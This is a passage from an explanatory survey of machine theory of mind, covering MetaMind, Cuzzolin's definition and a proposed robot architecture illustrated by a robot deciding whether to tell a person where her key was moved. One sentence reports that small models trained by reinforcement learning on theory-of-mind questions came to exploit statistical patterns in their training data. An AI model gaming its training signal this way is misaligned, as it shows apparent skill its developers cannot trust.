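The second term raises the score of suggestions that the context has made much more likely than usual. Suppose λ is 0.5. If "the user wants a reply" has a probability of 0.9 both with and without the context, it scores 0.45. If "the user is burnt out" has a probability of 0.4 in this context and 0.05 in general, it scores 1.24. This ranking improves conversation, since a reply to the bland suggestion would be useless. A robot that has to decide whether Ann needs help should use the probabilities themselves, not these scores.

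The Moral Agent also creates a problem of encapsulation. If the first agent infers that a remark at work may have a romantic motive, the Moral Agent may reinterpret it as admiration for a colleague. Professional norms are some evidence of what people intend, because most people follow them most of the time. But people also break them, and a system that rewrites an improper motive as a proper one puts its own standards into its model of the user, when it should apply them to its choice of reply.

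The final check has a gap similar to AutoToM's. It tests whether the reply fits the conversation and the selected suggestion, so a reply that fits a mistaken suggestion can still pass. The user's next message would be better evidence of whether the suggestion was right. *MetaMind* generates new suggestions each turn, although it can consult its memory. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) adapts MetaMind to longer conversations by updating its picture of the user each turn.

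### Learning about others from one's own behaviour

Another paper called *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to infer the goals and beliefs behind actions. The agent first learns alone, using its own history as labelled examples, since it knows its own goals and beliefs. It then checks its inferences by feeding the inferred goal and belief into its own decision process and seeing whether the same action comes out. After that, it applies the same inference to its teammates' actions and uses the results to plan.

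A robot could use its own log in just this way to learn about Ann, as long as she is similar enough to it. Wang and colleagues prove a condition that makes "similar enough" precise:

δ < γ / 2

Here δ measures how far the other agent's beliefs, expectations and decision rules differ from the observer's, and γ measures how differently two goals would show up in behaviour. If the condition holds, the observer identifies the right goal. The length of observation that guarantees success grows roughly with the square of δ, so the goals of less similar agents take longer to identify. The observer must also have already learned the true goal for itself, which is another version of the grain of truth, so a tidying robot that has never had the goal of getting tea could not recognise that goal in Ann.

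In this system, a "belief" is a list of numbers that summarises an agent's situation. The network infers another agent's belief from that agent's action and presumed goal, with no information about what the agent could see. It therefore could not use Ann's absence from the room to predict her mistake, and would have to wait for her to act before inferring her belief.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 13 small battles from the video game StarCraft. On one of the harder maps, it won 80.4 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the best rival. The same rival did slightly better on four easier maps. To test transfer, they replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. The system's median win rates then averaged 62.7 per cent, against 25.9 per cent for the rival.

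This is a substantial gain, but a narrow kind of transfer. The map stayed the same, the newcomer had the same type of training, and the agents could adjust their inference to the newcomer with a little extra practice. The comparison is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from inferring goals and beliefs.

Agents without such inference can become very dependent on familiar partners. In Cross and colleagues' cooking game, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did moderately well with a skilled partner, but its performance collapsed with an unhelpful one. It had learned to do one part of the job and relied on its partner for the rest.

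Developers can also train language models directly on theory-of-mind questions. In 2025, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam used reinforcement learning to train small models this way. The models improved on the kinds of question they were trained on, but not on a different benchmark, and longer training led them to exploit statistical patterns in the training data. Larger models may do better. Reports of transfer need checking, however, because the training and test data can share material. Cuzzolin mentions a video model that improved on the Social-IQ 2.0 test after training on the ToMLoc dataset, but his table of benchmarks shows that ToMLoc takes its videos from Social-IQ 2.0.

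| Design | Where it keeps its model of another agent | What changes the model | How the model affects action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychSim | Inside the agent's own beliefs | Events and messages | The planner simulates the other agent |
| Hypothetical Minds | A scored list of guesses for each player | Success at predicting the next move | The best guess shapes the plan |
| AutoToM | A temporary model for each question | Low confidence in the answer | It only answers questions |
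| MetaMind (conversation) | Suggestions for each turn, plus a memory of the user | The conversation and social norms | The selected suggestion shapes the reply |
| MetaMind (StarCraft) | Lists of numbers for each teammate | The teammate's actions | The planner combines the lists |

### Cuzzolin's definition

Cuzzolin's June 2026 paper tries to state what all such systems have in common. He defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a function f that produces a model of an agent:

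- f: A × E → M
- m: E → O

A is the set of possible agents, E is the set of environments as the observer perceives them, and M is the set of possible models. Each model m takes an environment and returns a collection of "insights" O, such as the agent's intention, emotional state or next decision. For Ann, f produces a model that takes the room and its recent history and returns what she believes or will do. A second version of the definition lets f work on classes of agents. The robot could begin with a model of visitors in general and develop one for Ann as it learns more about her.

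Cuzzolin bases the definition on eight principles:

1. The system should keep updating its models with experience.
2. Without evidence about an agent, it should use its own thinking to simulate that agent.
3. It should learn both by observing and by interacting.
4. It should combine simulation with hypotheses that it tests.
5. It should look for new evidence when an agent's behaviour is ambiguous.
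6. It should handle beliefs about beliefs.
7. It should produce several kinds of insight.
8. It should represent its uncertainty.

He finds that existing work neglects the first and fifth principles in particular, and that no benchmark he reviewed tests either.

The second principle is sensible for a robot that meets a stranger, because the robot needs an initial model of them. Cuzzolin adds that the other agent should seem similar enough, and the condition that Wang and colleagues prove shows why. The principle is riskier for language models, which in Ackerman's game tracked a teammate's knowledge better than their own. A robot that follows the principle should also mark which parts of its model of Ann it copied from its model of itself. Those parts are the most likely to be egocentric projection, so it should replace them first when evidence arrives.

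The definition excludes any system that doesn't learn, such as Dissing and Bolander's robot, which applies rules its designers wrote. Cuzzolin's reason is that people build up theory of mind over years of varied experience, so he expects one-off learning to fail. That is a good argument for letting a robot learn, but a weak one for making learning part of the definition. If an engineer switched off learning in a robot that understood Ann well, the robot would still understand her at first and would get worse at it only as she changed.

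Conversely, the formula also covers systems that Cuzzolin wants to exclude, such as a tracker that stores only Ann's usual route, because it counts "next decision" as an insight. A better test would be whether the model's output changes correctly when the only difference is what Ann has perceived. The formula also doesn't require the observer to use its insights, so it covers literal but not functional theory of mind.

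Action comes back in the "meta-model", Cuzzolin's blueprint for a complete agent. Its core is a simulation of the other agent, which starts from the self and changes with experience, together with a way to form and test hypotheses. Understanding others is only one of the agent's aims, so the agent maximises some combination h of many objectives:

h(g₁(t), …, g_N(t))

The four types of objective that concern theory of mind measure errors in predicting observable behaviour, rewards from interaction, whether hypotheses pass a statistical test, and uncertainty about the insights. An agent that tried only to reduce its uncertainty would have AutoToM's problem, since it could do so by settling on a wrong model of Ann. Also measuring its errors in predicting her observable behaviour guards against this.

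The blueprint covers all the main existing approaches as special cases, which Cuzzolin presents as a strength. But because it is so general, it gives a designer little guidance about which approach to choose. Nobody has built it yet.

### A reflective loop with other agents in it

The following design is more specific. It is a synthesis of the work above and in earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It keeps the two levels of a reflective architecture, including Lewis and Sarkadi's check on proposed actions, and adds six parts:

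- **A perception record.** For each event, the robot stores who could have perceived it and how likely it is that they did. The robot is on this list too, so the record also shows when its own information may be out of date.
- **A separate belief store for each agent.** Only events from that agent's perception record, and things the agent has heard from others, can change it. The robot can reason with its contents but can't act on them as its own beliefs.
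- **Joint inference of goals and beliefs.** The robot stores a probability for each combination, because an action is usually evidence about both.
- **A limit on nesting.** The robot normally models what Ann believes about the world. It goes one level deeper only when its choice depends on what she believes about the robot, for example when she might take its silence to mean that nothing has moved. Mu and colleagues' experiments are a warning against going deeper by default.
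- **A link to action values.** The robot uses its predictions to calculate the value of each available action, including speaking, and recalculates when a prediction changes in the middle of a task.
- **A monitor for the models of others.** Before Ann acts, the robot writes down what it expects and which assumptions the expectation depends on. Afterwards, it compares this with what she did.

The last part reuses the loop that a self-monitoring agent already has.

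### A wrong prediction and its repair

Suppose Ann stands at the window while the robot moves her key from the drawer to the shelf. The robot assumes that people at the window usually see into the room, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her having seen the move. When she comes in, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting the key and 0.1 to her wanting a pen from the drawer.

As before, a futile search takes Ann five minutes and listening to the robot takes her one. The robot calculates a 0.126 chance that she will look for the key in the drawer, so she would lose 0.63 minutes on average if it stayed silent. That is less than the minute she would spend listening, so the robot says nothing and carries on with the laundry.

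Ann walks towards the drawer. The robot's best estimate was that she had seen the move and wanted the key, and on that estimate the chance of this was only 0.05. As in BayesBeliefAgent, the monitor treats such an unlikely action as a contradiction and interrupts the laundry. The robot then updates its estimates:

| What Ann saw and wants | Before | Chance of going to the drawer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
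| Saw the move, wants the key | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Missed the move, wants the key | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Saw the move, wants the pen | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Missed the move, wants the pen | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The robot can't tell whether it was wrong about what she saw or about what she wants, but it doesn't need to know yet. There is now a 0.57 chance that she is looking for the key, so she would lose 2.85 minutes on average if the robot said nothing. The robot tells her that the key is on the shelf.

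Ann thanks the robot and says that the blind was down. The robot can now make three repairs. It records in her belief store that the key is on the shelf and that she learned this from the robot. It changes the event in the perception record to one she missed. It also lowers the value of the assumption that people at the window can see in. Under the update rule from *Hypothetical Minds*, a value of 0.76 would drop to 0.23, well below the threshold for relying on the assumption.

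Until the robot regains confidence in the assumption, or learns to check the blind, it might assign only a 50% chance that someone at the window has seen an event. If the same thing happened again, Ann would lose 2.25 minutes on average from the robot's silence, so it would speak as soon as she came in.

The mistake may have affected other decisions. For example, the robot may also have moved Ann's umbrella while she was at the window and decided not to mention it. If it logs which assumptions each decision relied on, it can find that decision and tell her about the umbrella. In a similar example from Nolte and colleagues, a person has arranged to meet a friend in a park. When the forecast changes to rain, she revisits only the decisions that relied on sunshine. Many self-monitoring architectures already keep such records of their own reasoning.

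In this episode, the robot could tell when to stop trusting its model of Ann from a record of how accurate its predictions about her had been, not from its confidence about the key.

This monitor can count a coincidence as evidence. If Ann had seen nothing and gone to the shelf to fetch a book, the robot would still have counted a correct prediction and trusted its assumption about the window more. It should therefore give the most weight to predictions made when rival explanations imply different actions. A robot that always tells Ann where her key is also never learns whether she already knew. It could sometimes ask her whether she saw the move, in line with Cuzzolin's fifth principle. If Ann is seldom at the window, the robot will have few chances to test its assumption on her, but it can learn faster by pooling its observations of everyone who stands there.

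### Whether the parts need to be separate

A designer might object that a capable general model will learn all of this by itself, and that six extra parts will only get in its way. Much of the evidence supports this objection. Language models can report other people's false beliefs without a dedicated component, and newer models gain less from SimToM's filtering than GPT-3.5 did. Szlatincsán and colleagues found that explicit predictions about a partner can make teamwork worse. *AutoToM* and the conversational *MetaMind* report their main gains with GPT-4o and GPT-4, so the gains may be smaller or absent with current models.

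Nor does an explicit part guarantee that the system uses it, as the belief output in Doering and colleagues' pedestrian model showed.

The main argument for separate parts is that they can be inspected and corrected. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that agents which stand in for people need reasoning that is "structured, revisable, and traceable". Behaviour that only looks plausible is a poor guide to how people would respond if circumstances changed. In the episode with the blind, the robot could find the faulty assumption, correct it once, and identify the other decision that assumption had affected. An engineer who found the same fault in a large network might have to retrain it, which could change other behaviour too.

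A separate part doesn't have to be written by hand. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a learned model of other agents partly so that people could understand those agents without redesigning them to reveal their internal states. The designer can therefore write each part, train it or leave its job to a general model.

However capable a general model is, it has no information about who was in the room on Tuesday, or what it predicted about Ann last week, unless those facts are stored where it can access them. The perception record and the log of predictions should therefore exist in some form. Withholding facts from the model is also still worthwhile where mistakes matter, because even some strong models leaked facts from their input in Zhang's role-playing tests.

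Interpretation suits the general model better, because working out whether Ann noticed something, or what she probably wants from the drawer, takes more everyday knowledge than anyone could write down. The program that does the reasoning in between is the part most likely to become unnecessary, since the strongest models that You and colleagues tested could already apply HOPTRACE's search rules themselves with little loss.

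Experiments could settle most of this. A designer could build the full loop, test it in unfamiliar situations, and remove one part at a time while the general model keeps access to the same information. If the robot does as well without the belief store, the designer should leave it out. There is a stronger case for keeping the log of predictions, because without it neither the robot nor its designer can tell how often the robot's model of Ann has been right.
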